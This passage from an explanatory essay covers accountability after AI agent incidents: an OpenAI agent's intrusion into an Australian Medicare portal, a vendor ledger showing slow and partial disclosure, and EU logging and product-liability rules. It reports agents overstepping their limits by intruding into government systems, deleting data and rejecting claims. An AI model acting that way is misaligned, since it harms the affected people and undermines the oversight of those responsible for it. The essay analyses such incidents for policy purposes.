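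Services Australia also had logs, but no one had detected the breach from them. Kwon agreed that it might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to examine why government systems had not detected it. Once the agency knew where to look, its staff used the logs to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI reported. Without the logs, the only account of the intrusion would have come from OpenAI, the company responsible for it.

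Storing evidence is evidently much easier than noticing what is in it. OpenAI told the inquiry that it had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. It is spending over US$500,000 a day to have models search about 50 petabytes of data for more incidents. By contrast, an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine describes a test at the UK's AI Security Institute in which monitoring picked up unusual traffic from an agent and staff contained the incident within an hour.

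Parliament questioned OpenAI and the company apologised, so there has been some accountability in Bovens's sense, though the consequences are less clear. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but didn't release the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), so the public can't compare them with OpenAI's account. The recommendation Bot Mutiny quotes is only to "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit, although its headline describes Australia as requiring companies to report AI incidents.

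Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans a regulator and "significant penalties". The penalties would apply to future incidents. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a reposted news story, states that the agent broke no current law and that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of an investigation doesn't show that the intrusion was lawful.

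### How much companies disclose

Manifold Security, an AI security vendor, keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators didn't intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* gives the ledger's totals as of 30 October 2026.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Incidents, July 2025 to September 2026 | 59 |
| Median time from the first harmful action to disclosure | 70 days |
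| Incidents with the root cause fully disclosed | 24% |
| Incidents with the exact model and version disclosed | 12% |

The Medicare intrusion took about 14 weeks to become public, somewhat longer than the median. Only about 14 of the 59 disclosures gave a full root cause, and about seven identified the exact model, which makes the others harder to replicate.

Manifold has a commercial interest in making agents look poorly supervised, and someone had to judge what counts as "fully" disclosed. Any compiler would also have missed disclosures that are still to come. An incident from August 2026 could enter the ledger only if someone disclosed it within about three months. The true median is therefore probably longer than 70 days, and incidents that companies never disclose aren't counted at all.

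The ledger measures only what companies publish. A company may have a complete log but withhold the root cause for legal or security reasons. Better logging wouldn't make the company publish the cause, but a duty to disclose might.

### Logging duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Both the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it, must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period.

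For most systems, the Act doesn't list the fields a log must contain, and its logging article doesn't mention hashes or signatures. A system could arguably comply without recording the one approval an investigator needs. The customer who discovered in June that the agent had rejected her claim in October might also find the log deleted, since the minimum retention period would have ended in April.

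The duty wouldn't cover her claim in any case. High-risk systems are mainly those used in listed areas, such as recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits, and those that serve as safety components of regulated products. An agent that handles kettle refunds is in neither group, nor is an ordinary coding agent or one that sorts email. The Act probably wouldn't have required logs from the agents behind most of the deletions that made the news.

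The EU has also postponed these duties. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### When missing evidence counts against the company

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive sets rules for who has to prove what after harm has occurred. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, so the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness.

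She normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is difficult when the company holds the evidence. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.

The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

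- The company fails to disclose the evidence it was supposed to hand over.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage.

Courts must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

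These rules partly answer the claim that no one is responsible when the record is missing. The claimant can win without an explanation, and a company that withholds its log weakens its case. But a court can order a company to disclose only evidence at its disposal, so a company that never kept a log may avoid the presumption that a more careful company would face for refusing to disclose its log.

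The directive's preamble narrows this gap by treating a product that lacks legally required means of logging as breaching a safety requirement. But the law does not require logging for most agents, and the AI Act's duty for high-risk systems starts almost a year after the directive applies. Until then, a claimant whose agent kept no log will probably have to rely on an obvious malfunction or on technical complexity.

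The directive also covers only some losses. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damaged property and the destruction of data that they don't use professionally. Someone whose agent deleted the family photographs may have a claim, but a company that lost its production database doesn't, and neither does a customer whose only loss is the £40 they are owed.

The directive takes effect through national law, which member states had to adapt by 9 December 2026. If a country is late, a claimant generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, although courts have to interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. Countries can also differ, within limits, on whether a company escapes liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect. The directive doesn't cover a dispute between a shop and a customer in Great Britain.

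Australia is considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by AI systems, which could stop companies that keep no logs from escaping responsibility. Under the UK's Bribery Act, which works similarly, a company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless it can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. If Australia adopted the same defence for AI, a company that kept no records of its agents' limits, approvals and alerts would have little evidence to defend itself with.
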